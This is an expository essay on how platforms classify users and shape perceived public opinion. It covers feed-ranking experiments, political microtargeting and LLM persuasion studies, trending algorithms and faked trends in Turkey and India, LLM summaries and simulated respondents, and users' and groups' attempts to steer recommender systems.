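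The experiment gives little support to the filter bubble argument, even though opinions shifted. The algorithm showed Democrats slightly more from the other side, as conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts they saw in the ranked feed and 5.4 per cent in the chronological one. But it also favoured activists from each user's own side. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on how they felt about the two parties. The shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

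### Re-ranking hostile posts

Other researchers have changed which posts X ranks highly while leaving the rest of its algorithm in place. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American users before the 2024 election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The software treated posts with at least four of these signs as polarising, and they made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

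After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others. People then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. But the effects only just reached statistical significance, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. The polarising posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this didn't show up in the survey after the experiment.

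A larger study suggests that such effects can appear over a longer period. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered desktop users' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for six months around the same election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds and the rest got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another also moved insults down. Others added news from credible outlets, or replaced political posts with ones that supporters of both parties were likely to value or that challenged stereotypes about those supporters.

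Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the median person to roughly the 49th percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would see the changes on their phones too and people who write posts would adapt. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it.

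### Ranking is more than a category

Most of these experiments can't isolate the effect of a person's category, because they tested a ranking as a whole. Someone who switches to X's "For you" feed gets posts chosen partly by predictions about them, but also posts that are popular with users generally. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. If X promoted the same conservative activists to everyone, users' opinions could shift even if X hadn't categorised any of them. Piccardi and colleagues classified posts, not people, and moved hostile posts down regardless of who was reading.

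Nyhan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of an inferred category, because their experiment used Meta's predictions of users' political leanings to decide which sources were like-minded. Reducing that category's influence changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on what they thought. However, Meta still used everything else it had inferred about them in the rest of the ranking.

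A more direct test would rank half the participants' feeds using their own profiles and the other half using random strangers' profiles. The ranking would favour popular or provocative posts equally in both groups, so any difference in opinion between them would come from the profiles. A platform could run this test easily, but outsiders using a browser extension would struggle because they can reorder only the posts they can collect.

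### Cambridge Analytica

Political campaigns classify people to persuade them, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became the best-known example. A personality quiz on Facebook collected data from about 87 million profiles. The firm bought the data and used it to generate targeted advertisements for the 2016 US election, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). The firm had boasted that it could work out voters' personalities and choose messages to suit them. It went out of business in 2018, after the scandal broke.

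The Cambridge Analytica case returned to court in 2026, and on 25 September a jury in Santa Fe found that Facebook had wilfully deceived the public in 26 of 29 statements, including nine about its response to the scandal (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion. Meta said it would appeal and called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Most other states had already given up such claims for about $459 million in total, as part of a child safety settlement with Meta.

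The judgment concerns statements Facebook made to people, many of them about hate speech and misinformation. Rijo (2026) describes the jury's form in *Meta loses New Mexico Facebook trial as jury finds 43.9 million violations*. For each statement, jurors had to decide whether Facebook had acted deceptively, whether it had done so wilfully and how many violations resulted. They also had to decide whether Facebook's practices in each subject area were unconscionable, and found that they were. The jury was not asked whether Cambridge Analytica's advertisements had changed anyone's vote.

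The jury's total of 43.9 million violations reflects how many people each of Facebook's statements might have misled, so it doesn't measure whether Cambridge Analytica's targeted advertisements persuaded anyone either. For each of 11 statements made through news outlets, the jury counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the population of New Mexico. For each of the 15 made through Facebook's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users.

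### Does targeting make a message more persuasive?

One of the 2020 experiments removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no effect on a range of political attitudes, according to Stray and colleagues' review of earlier work. The advertisements were therefore probably not changing opinions much. The experiment doesn't settle whether targeting helps, because it removed both sides' advertisements, whose effects may have cancelled out.

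A test of targeting has to compare it with the best single message a campaign could send to everyone. Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally common types of voter, worriers and optimists. The economy message moves worriers by 4 points and optimists by 2. The community message moves worriers by 1 point and optimists by 3. Sending everyone the economy message moves people by 3 points on average, and perfect targeting moves them by 3.5. But if the campaign classifies only 70 per cent of each type correctly, the average falls to 2.9, which is worse than not targeting. Targeting beats the single message only when more than 75 per cent of the labels are right, a standard many of the data brokers' labels didn't meet.

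In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison with advertisements about American policy issues. They tested the advertisements on one set of people, used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, and then tried the predictions on others. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and targeting by more than one characteristic did not increase it. A campaign that knows which party someone supports may therefore gain little from a detailed profile.

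Language models make it affordable to write a different message for each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment with 8,587 participants in which GPT-4 was given facts about individuals and wrote political messages for them on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them didn't help. Tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be chance.

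Other experiments have found some benefit. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities worked better than unmatched ones. Of these tests, this one is closest to what Cambridge Analytica said it could do. But the researchers measured how persuasive people said the advertisements were, not whether the advertisements changed their minds.

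Personal details may matter more in a conversation, where a model can use them as the argument develops. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where one of them did better. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage. But *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, found that training a model to persuade and telling it how to argue made more difference than personalising what it wrote.

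Most of these experiments used facts that participants had supplied themselves. Inferred categories contain more errors, so a campaign that relied on them would probably gain less. Targeting might still save it money. If Ruth never votes and Omar always votes but is undecided, the campaign can advertise only to Omar, even if it shows him the same message it would have shown everyone.

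## Does showing a public a picture of itself change it?

Personalised feeds differ between users, but a trending list shows everyone in a city or country the same topics and presents them as what people there are talking about. In the summary of a talk at Data & Society, a research institute, Gillespie contrasts recommendations, which pick out what may be relevant to "you", with trending algorithms, which pick out what is popular with "us". People may start discussing a topic because they saw it on the list. The list would then partly reflect its own effects, just as the prediction about Ines's political clicks came true because the app acted on it.

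### How a trending algorithm works

A list of the words people use most would hardly change from day to day. Gillespie jokes in Culture Digitally's *Can an algorithm be wrong?* that it might read like a grammar exercise on pronouns. A trending algorithm therefore looks for topics that people are mentioning more than usual. Twitter's data scientists describe a common method. The software counts the posts about a topic in each hour, estimates how many to expect, and compares the difference with the ups and downs that chance alone would produce. If posts arrive independently, chance moves an hourly count by roughly the square root of its expected value, so a simple score is

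$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{posts this hour} - \text{expected posts}}{\sqrt{\text{expected posts}}}$$

| Topic | Expected posts | Posts this hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Growing | 10,000 | 12,000 | 20 |
| Sudden | 50 | 1,500 | 205 |

The steady topic has almost seven times as many posts as the sudden one, but its score is zero. It would need about 30,500 posts in an hour to match the sudden topic's score. Gradual growth may not raise a topic's score much, because the expected count also rises. A topic that grows by 10 per cent a day is ten times as large after about 24 days, but it may never score much above zero if engineers build recent growth into the expected count.

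Real posts don't arrive independently, since people repost and answer one another, so engineers have to estimate normal variation from past data. They also choose a threshold, and a low one catches topics sooner but lists more flukes. Twitter's team writes that no single method is best. The formula also affects how topics rank. A plain ratio would rate a topic that went from 1 post to 30 the same as one that went from 50 to 1,500, because both grew thirtyfold. The score above would be 29 for the first and 205 for the second.

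Twitter also considered whether a topic had trended before, whether the posts were original or mostly retweets, and whether the people posting came from several networks or one close cluster. When it changed the algorithm in May 2010, it apologised to the singer Justin Bieber, a permanent favourite who would fall down the list as a result.

### The dispute over #OccupyWallStreet

In autumn 2011, supporters of Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement camped in a New York park, noticed that #OccupyWallStreet was missing from Twitter's Trends list for the city. The hashtag had trended in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco, according to Nieman Lab's *Why hasn't #OccupyWallStreet trended in New York?* (2011), and #OccupyBoston had trended in many American cities but never in Boston. Some people suspected censorship, but Twitter replied that it was not blocking terms related to the protest "in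 any way, shape or form".

Gilad Lotan of SocialFlow, a social media company, analysed how often people had used the protest's hashtags and where those hashtags had trended. He found that interest had grown steadily, without a clear spike. If New Yorkers usually posted 2,000 tweets an hour about the protest and one evening posted 2,200, while people in Vancouver went from 20 to 200, the formula would give New York a score of about 4.5 and Vancouver 40. The protest could fail to trend in New York because people there talked about it all the time. Lotan added that supporters had split their posts among several hashtags, and that the protest was competing with bursts of tweets about Steve Jobs and Kim Kardashian's wedding.

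Events in November supported his explanation. After police cleared the camp, the phrase "Occupy Wall Street" finally trended, though the hashtag did not, according to Nieman Lab's *In which Occupy Wall Street (though not #occupywallstreet) finally trends on Twitter* (2011). A company trying to hide the movement would be unlikely to have listed it on the night it was making the most news.

Gillespie agreed that Twitter had probably not censored the protest. He thought the company had good reason to want such topics on the list, since it had been happy to take credit for its role in the Arab uprisings. In his view, people who said Twitter had tampered with the list were assuming it would otherwise have been accurate. But Twitter had decided what counted as a trend, and users took the result as a measure of what mattered. Public Radio Tulsa (2011) reported that he also compared the algorithm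 with news editors who prefer the latest story to a continuing one.

According to Gillespie, someone whose topic is missing from Twitter's trending list can't tell whether Twitter removed it, whether it is popular but steady, or whether fewer people care about it than they thought. Twitter can't resolve this uncertainty by publishing its exact criteria, because spammers and campaigners would use them to get onto the list. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since Lotan made good progress on the question by counting tweets himself, though only because Twitter then let outsiders collect enough of them.

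Suspicions of interference have stronger support on Weibo, a Chinese platform with a similar Hot Search List. Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, recorded the list every five minutes for about four months in 2020. Some hashtags stayed fixed at particular ranks while others moved, and hashtags about international politics were unusually common at three of the four ranks where this happened. Hardly any new hashtags appeared between midnight and 7 a.m., a sharper break than sleeping habits would explain. The researchers had no inside access, but they concluded that Weibo had probably intervened. In 2021 Weibo responded to criticism by publishing a formula that multiplies the sum of searches, discussion and views by an interaction rate, but this would not explain why a hashtag stays fixed at one rank.

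### Faked trends in Turkey and India

A sudden rise is easier to fake than a large following. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, found more than 19,000 keywords that had trended in Turkey between 2015 and 2019 with the help of coordinated, automated posts, which in most cases had created the trend from nothing. About 108,000 accounts took part, including fake accounts and real people's accounts that the attackers had compromised. Forty-three accounts whose owners seemed to support the opposition had posted a hashtag declaring love for President Erdoğan. The researchers contacted 13 owners, who either had not known about the activity or felt unable to do anything about it.

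In the summer of 2019, faked trends made up about 47 per cent of the daily top five in Turkey and about 20 per cent of the top ten worldwide. Istanbul reran an election that summer, so these shares may have been unusually high. Some faked topics never caught on, such as an advertisement for a café that drew no posts from anyone outside the operation. But a slogan meaning "Syrians Get Out" spread to the wider public and caused a controversy. Twitter acknowledged the problem when the researchers reported it in July 2019, but a later version of the paper says that trends were still being faked in February 2021.

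Party volunteers did something similar in India before the 2019 general election. Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Trend Alert*, joined 664 WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party. They found 75 campaigns in which organisers asked supporters to post prewritten tweets with a chosen hashtag. On average, only 141 people copied these tweets, but 69 of the 75 hashtags reached the national trending list, where they stayed for about ten hours. Based on how often tweets repeated the same text, the researchers estimate that supporters promoted 624 to 1,131 hashtags this way.

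The Indian trends are harder to dismiss as fake, because the people behind them supported Modi. Most joined only one or two campaigns, and Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone had paid them. Twitter's rules banned "artificial" amplification but allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause. The organisers could say they were only doing what parties do when they fill a square for a rally, but people who see a rally usually know that a party called it. Someone who saw the hashtag on the Trends list had no such clue and could easily think Indians had taken up the subject by themselves.

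### How many people join in because of the list?

With most trends, researchers cannot separate the effect of the list from the effect of the news. People who tweet about the Super Bowl while it is trending may have seen the list, or they may be watching the game. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by studying faked trends, which somebody had started without an event to prompt them. They took 418 Turkish hashtags from July 2019 and the 75 Indian ones, and removed the tweets they could identify as part of the manipulation. The remaining tweets came from people who had picked up the hashtag somewhere.

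The researchers then sorted these people by where they had probably seen it. If an account that someone followed had already used the hashtag, they assumed that the person had found it through their network. If not, they assumed that the person had found it on the Trends list. They estimated the effect of the list with this model:

$$\ln(\text{expected tweets}) = h + g\,t + m\,N + L\,(\lambda + k\,t)$$

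The model predicts the logarithm of the number of tweets with a hashtag in each five-minute period t. L is 1 when the hashtag is on the list and 0 when it isn't. The term with g accounts for growth already under way, and the term with k allows that growth to change once the hashtag trends. N accounts for tweets that spread through people's networks, and h is a constant that differs between hashtags. With these accounted for, λ measures the jump when the hashtag reaches the list. Because the model predicts a logarithm, a λ of 0.47 would mean 1.6 times as many tweets, and 0.83 would mean 2.3 times as many.

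Schlessinger and colleagues found that trending raised the number of new tweets by 60 to 130 per cent within five minutes. The percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. If four people had been finding and using a hashtag every five minutes, a rise of 130 per cent would bring the number to about nine, or one extra tweet a minute, which is roughly the average effect the researchers report. By comparison, the hashtags in the Indian campaigns had collected an average of 42,400 tweets by the time they left the list, or about 70 a minute if spread over ten hours.

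The effect faded quickly and varied widely between hashtags. In Turkey, reaching the top ten added only about 4 per cent to the effect of being on the list at all, which could easily be chance. The list does feed back into the conversation, but the effect seems too weak to keep a topic going for long.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some people may have seen a hashtag in their ranked feed or on a private account, which would make the list look more influential than it was. But the researchers also attributed a tweet to someone's network if an account that person followed had already used the hashtag, even if the person never noticed the earlier post. This would make the list look less influential. The BJP's main account had 17.4 million followers in January 2022, so a single tweet from it would rule out millions of people. Schlessinger and colleagues think the true effect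 may be larger than their estimate but is probably still modest. Dean Eckles, one of the four researchers, was a paid consultant to Twitter while they were revising the paper.

The Turkish evidence is less ambiguous than the Indian evidence. Many of the Indian hashtags supported a BJP event or government programme, so some users may have been responding to news rather than to the list. The Indian data also showed less precisely when a hashtag reached the list, though the estimates stayed similar when the researchers left out the uncertain period. But many of the Turkish hashtags advertised things like gambling sites, and a list might have a larger effect for a subject that people care about.

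### New audiences

A party that wants to change the subject of conversation may care more about who posts the extra tweets than about how many there are. Schlessinger and colleagues found that people who picked up a hashtag from the trending list were less active and had fewer connections than those who found it through their network, but their followers were less likely to have come across it already. In India, about 40 per cent of their followers were first exposed to the hashtag through them, compared with about 20 per cent for people who found it through their network.

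At these rates, a less popular person with 100 followers would bring the hashtag to 40 new people, and a more popular one with 300 would bring it to 60. The list can bring the hashtag to a different audience, though not necessarily to more new people per tweet. Most of a BJP activist's followers presumably support the party already. A student who sees the hashtag on the list and tweets about it may have followers who have never thought much about it, though the student may be tweeting to make fun of it.

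The study counted only people who used the hashtag. Many more may have read the list, formed an impression of what Indians were talking about and posted nothing. Newspapers and news sites also picked up 32 of the 75 Indian campaigns, according to Jakesch and colleagues, and their readers don't appear in the tweet counts.

### Do journalists and politicians treat metrics as public opinion?

Media companies have long measured audiences' tastes and shown them the results, partly as advertising, Gillespie notes in Social Media Collective's *#trendingistrending* (2016). Journalists use such figures too. McGregor's *Watching the Democratic debate tonight* (2019) describes her analysis of 385 news stories that used social media to represent public opinion during the 2016 US election. Nearly 75 per cent used posts or metrics to show which candidate was ahead or behind. James Hohmann of *The Washington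 Post* told her that, based on online mentions, he could say "definitively" the morning after a debate that Bernie Sanders had won.

McGregor chose stories that already treated social media as public opinion, so her figures don't show how common the practice is. She also interviewed 18 of the journalists, many of whom began with a theory and then looked for posts to illustrate it, often in their own feeds, where they mostly followed other journalists. Social media companies also sent newsrooms their metrics and formed partnerships with them. For another study, *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, McGregor interviewed 13 professionals from the 2016 presidential campaigns, who used social media both to find out what the public thought and to show others that the public was on their side.

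Journalists and campaigners can therefore help create the reaction they report. According to notes on snurb.info from a talk by McGregor, journalists may partly be observing their own "ripple effect". If a newspaper reports that a candidate is winning on Twitter, and readers go to Twitter to discuss the report, the candidate's mentions will rise again. This loop could be stronger than the one Schlessinger and colleagues measured, but nobody seems to have measured it.

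NTNU's *Can we observe public opinion on Twitter?* describes a study that compared Twitter data with polls and election results and found that the data gave a glimpse of public opinion, "but a distorted one". A reporter cannot tell from a list or a count how large the distortion is on a particular day.

Politicians say they rely on social media much less than journalists do, judging by these interviews. Walgrave and Soontjens (2023), in *How politicians learn about public opinion*, surveyed 898 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2018 and asked them to rank eight sources by how useful they were for learning what the public wanted. With 8 as the most useful, direct contact with citizens averaged 6.34, traditional media 5.71 and messages on social media 3.90. Opinion polls scored slightly lower, at 3.76 for other organisations' polls and 3.70 for those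 of the politician's own party.

This is good evidence that politicians don't simply judge public opinion from social media. But they may prefer to say that they listen to citizens, and the high ranking of traditional media means that social media could still influence them indirectly. A minister who ignores Twitter may read a newspaper article about what is trending there.

Earlier research, mostly on marketing, had found that high numbers of likes could make a post more persuasive than low ones under certain conditions. In *The phantom effect of social media*, Goren, Beeri and Vashdi (2022) asked 100 Israeli local councillors to rank five policy areas, such as health, welfare and sports. Each councillor then saw a message about public opinion on the area they had ranked last, and ranked all five again.

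| What the councillor saw | Councillors | Moved the area up |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook post with 57 likes | 32 | 15.6% |
| Facebook post with no count of likes | 31 | 35.5% |
| Newspaper report | 37 | 10.8% |

Goren and colleagues had predicted that the post without a like count would have the most effect. They reason that a politician who doesn't know how popular a demand is will worry about ignoring something that many voters want. A count of 57 likes, about the average for local politicians' posts, gave them less reason to worry.

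The comparison between the two Facebook posts is weaker than the paper suggests. It rests on 11 councillors against 5, and the reported chi-square of 3.28 falls short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. A post with 5,000 likes might also have had a quite different effect. Still, the experiment suggests that showing politicians a measure of public support doesn't necessarily make them more responsive, and may reassure them that they can safely ignore a demand.

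### Summaries written by language models

A Trends list shows which topics people are discussing but not much of what they think about them. Language models can now read thousands of comments and describe the opinions in a paragraph. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. The researchers asked 300 Americans for their views on each of ten questions, had the models summarise the answers, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

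To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Every model gave lower scores to opinions from people who said yes. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI was changing people's lives. The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions unlike the others, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. When they picked groups of the same size at random, the difference almost disappeared.

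The two methods found largely different people. One person wrote that more data was needed on tariffs and felt alone in this view, though many others had written something similar. Another argued that tariffs would help restart conversations about race, a very unusual view, but did not feel in the minority. A summary can leave out both views, though only the first person is likely to expect that.

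Some underrepresentation is unavoidable in a short text. If 900 people want a bridge repaired and 100 want it replaced for ten different reasons, no paragraph can adequately cover all ten. The scores also came from a model the researchers trained on people's ratings, and they correlated only moderately with those ratings, at about 0.48. General-purpose models did much worse as judges, at about 0.20 or below. The researchers did not test summaries of social media posts, and AI companies have since released stronger models than the ones in the study.

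*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that language models summarising European Parliament debates represented speakers less faithfully when their languages had less training text available. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations. The pattern is more troubling than the omission of minority opinions, because the need to keep a summary short can't excuse representing speakers of some languages less faithfully.

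A summary of social media posts would also inherit their faults. If a model had summarised one of the Indian hashtags in its first minutes, it could have described the prewritten tweets accurately and still misled readers about what Indians thought. A fluent summary might even hide the repetition that let Jakesch and colleagues detect the campaigns.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can also skip the posts and ask a language model to answer a survey as if it were a retired farmer or a young woman in a city. If they repeat this with thousands of descriptions, they get what looks like an opinion poll, although no people answered the questions.

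*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that for many groups and issues, such answers varied much less than real people's. Minority views shrank or vanished, so groups looked more united than they are. The paper attributes this to the way models generate text. A model speaking as a member of a group tends to produce the most common or stereotypical view that its training data associate with that group. The title refers to Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions everyone repeats.

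The paper also found that the answers were inconsistent at different levels of detail. To see how this can happen, suppose, as an extreme case, that a country has two regions of equal size, and a new tax has 60 per cent support in the north and 30 per cent in the south, so national support is 45 per cent. If the researchers mention only the country, a model that always gives a group's most common answer will answer no for every simulated citizen, which makes support 0 per cent. If they mention the regions, it will answer yes for everyone in the north and no for everyone in the south, which makes support 50 per cent. The second figure is close to the truth only by luck, and the simulation leaves out the 40 per cent of northerners who oppose the tax.

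Real models don't always give the most common answer, and newer ones may vary their answers more. Researchers can also test a simulated poll, unlike a Trends list, by putting the same questions to real people. But they would mostly want a simulation where no real poll exists. Walgrave and Soontjens suggest that politicians rank polls so low partly because many issues have none. On those issues, nobody could easily tell whether a simulated public resembled the real one.

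## What can people do about the categories they are put in?

Suppose Ines wants the video app to stop treating her as someone who repairs bicycles. She can scroll past the repair videos, press "Not interested", or use her legal rights to see and challenge the data the company holds about her. If she only wants different videos, scrolling may be enough. Removing the label is harder, and she may never find out whether it is gone.

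### Folk theories

Ines scrolls past bicycle videos because she believes the app tracks what she skips. A belief like this about how an app works is called a folk theory, and it guides how she uses the app. People form folk theories from their own feeds and from what other users tell them. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) describes a user of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform also called RedNote, who thought the app took several visits to detect an interest in anime but responded immediately to a search for arguments between men and women. The user couldn't check this, but anyone who believes it has a reason to avoid such searches.

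Some folk theories become shared tactics. *Girlhood Feminism as Soft Resistance* (2025) describes women on Xiaohongshu who add a baby food hashtag to intimate posts because they believe the platform seldom shows parenting content to men. Zhou and Zhou summarise another study of the practice, based on 5,800 posts and interviews with 24 users, which found that the tactic changed as the hashtags became more widely visible. Misleading signals are generally vulnerable to this kind of visibility. If men start clicking on posts with the baby food hashtag, a model trained on clicks will learn to show them more of these posts.

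### Do people change what they click?

Engineers usually separate explicit feedback, such as a "like", from implicit feedback, such as time spent watching, which people supposedly give without thinking. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) argues that the distinction has blurred, because people now deliberately use ordinary behaviour to influence their feeds.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more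 weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. The group given no information fell in between. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have hurried through the music to give the software more to learn from. Participants over 35 adapted about as much as younger ones, although the researchers had expected them to adapt less.

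Some participants may simply have been trying to do what the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told only about listening time gave fewer ratings, although nobody had mentioned ratings to them. That is a good answer, but information about the algorithm had much the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. Those who expected none had nothing to gain from teaching the software their tastes, so they may have acted out of habit or helpfulness. Comparing people who did and didn't expect recommendations therefore gives better evidence of planning ahead.

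Nearly half the participants also said they did this on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked because they feared being shown too many similar ones. A platform would record ignoring something as a lack of interest, so people's efforts to improve their feeds can make their inferred categories less accurate. The experiment couldn't test whether such tactics work, because the player chose every song at random.

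### Personalisation as a boundary

Xiaohongshu's users have also discussed personalisation as a way to keep groups of people apart. The platform, which is reputed to have mostly female users, launched a World Cup channel in June 2026, and many users saw it as an attempt to attract men. Zhou and Zhou collected 808 comments from eight busy discussions about the change and analysed the 262 that were relevant.

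Many commenters were relaxed about the newcomers because they didn't expect to meet them. One wrote that men and women on the platform "often do not even see each other". Another compared her feed of cats, dogs and anime with a friend's feed of make-up and travel. They used "information bubble" approvingly. Others found that unwanted content still got through. One man said that a single click on "not interested" got rid of a topic, but another user had clicked it at least fifty times and was still seeing football.

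Ninety-seven comments mentioned a way of dealing with the change. In 52, the main method was relying on personalisation or filtering content, and in 15 it was blocking or reporting people. People's proposals depended heavily on what they blamed. Of 41 comments that blamed the algorithm and proposed a response, 38 proposed a technical one. Of 23 that blamed the new men or the community, only two proposed a technical response, while 12 favoured measures such as blocking, reporting or excluding people.

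The association is strong, but part of it may come from the way the researchers coded the comments. Someone who complains that "not interested" doesn't work is both blaming the algorithm and naming a technical response. The researchers also chose the busiest discussions, which probably attracted people with stronger feelings. The comments are still useful evidence of what people want from a category. These users wanted the platform to classify everyone well enough to keep strangers out of their feeds, not to stop classifying them. The only way they had to fix this was to use the same buttons that had failed.

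### Groups that coordinate their data

Ines can change how a model classifies her by changing what she watches, but she can hardly change what it has learned about people in general, because her records are a tiny fraction of its training data. A group can do more, and in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large the group has to be.

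Suppose some freelancers want a hiring platform's software to link an unusual phrase with a particular skill. They all add the phrase to their résumés and list the skill. Once the company has trained its classifier on the résumés, anyone who uses the phrase should get the label. If the classifier fits the data perfectly, the chance that this works for a randomly chosen person is at least

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

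Here α is the group's share of all résumés, and ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the phrase. Δ measures how strongly those ordinary résumés point to some other label, and is at most 1.

With 30,000 résumés and in the worst case (Δ = 1), a group of 30 people (α = 0.001) succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time if the phrase appears in only one in 10,000 ordinary résumés. If it appears in one in 100, the formula guarantees the same success rate only for a group of about 2,700. A small group can therefore succeed by choosing a phrase that hardly anyone else uses.

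Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 real résumés from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten computing skills. Near-perfect success required changing both the text and the labels of fewer than 100 résumés, or only the text of a few hundred. The researchers ran the models themselves, so no company was looking for suspicious phrases. A client might also object to a skill label that someone got by using a particular phrase.

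Music fans could use a gentler method, which is to promote a new song by adding it to their playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested ways of doing this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*. They took a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer had released and trained it on Spotify playlists. Adding the song at the same position in every playlist did little. Putting it just before a popular song, or just after a rare one, worked much better. The model recommends only the songs that best fit a playlist, so a song that almost makes the list isn't recommended at all. Fans can get their song onto the list by concentrating on similar playlists, or on rare songs for which the model has little other evidence.

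With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the training data. At that rate, fans who controlled one playlist in 10,000 would get the song recommended for one playlist in 400. Other songs lost little, and the losses did not fall on any particular artist. But this test also used stored data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which covers similar work, leaves to future research the app that would coordinate the fans.

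Fans do organise on this scale without such an app. Zhang (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years studying online fan groups, including 43 core fans who mobilise millions of others. The core fans persuade people to take part, build a shared understanding of the algorithms and adapt their plans to different platforms. Most other groups are less united. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) notes that real campaigns tend to split into several groups with different sizes, strategies and goals, whereas most research assumes only one. Its formulas let each group estimate its chances while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

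Coordination is also open to anyone. The Modi supporters who pushed hashtags onto India's trending list did much the same as the music fans. Whether people call it resistance or manipulation probably depends on what they think of the cause. Coordination also requires people to know they belong to the same group, which rules out most inferred categories.

### What happens after "Not interested"

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can get TikTok to drop a topic. They used automated accounts in the mobile app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new ones. Several accounts could then start with the same history and behave differently, so any later difference in their feeds would come from their behaviour.

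The accounts first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Within 200 videos, the chosen topic made up 38 to 45 per cent of the feed. For an account that had shown no interest in anything, cooking made up 8.5 per cent of the feed and the other two topics 1.5 per cent.

The researchers then tried to undo this. In a test with cooking, they compared three ways of behaving over the next 200 videos, using two accounts for each.

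| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Pressing the button brought an account's feed close to the feed of an account with no history, even though the account had watched each video before pressing it. In the full experiment, which had five runs for each topic, the button worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs and about as well in the other five.

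In the last stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began to watch it again. Among accounts that had skipped it, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, it came back in five. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The word fits a gambler who has been trying to avoid betting videos and gives in one evening. But someone who has started to enjoy cooking again would want this response, and the app can't easily distinguish between the two cases.

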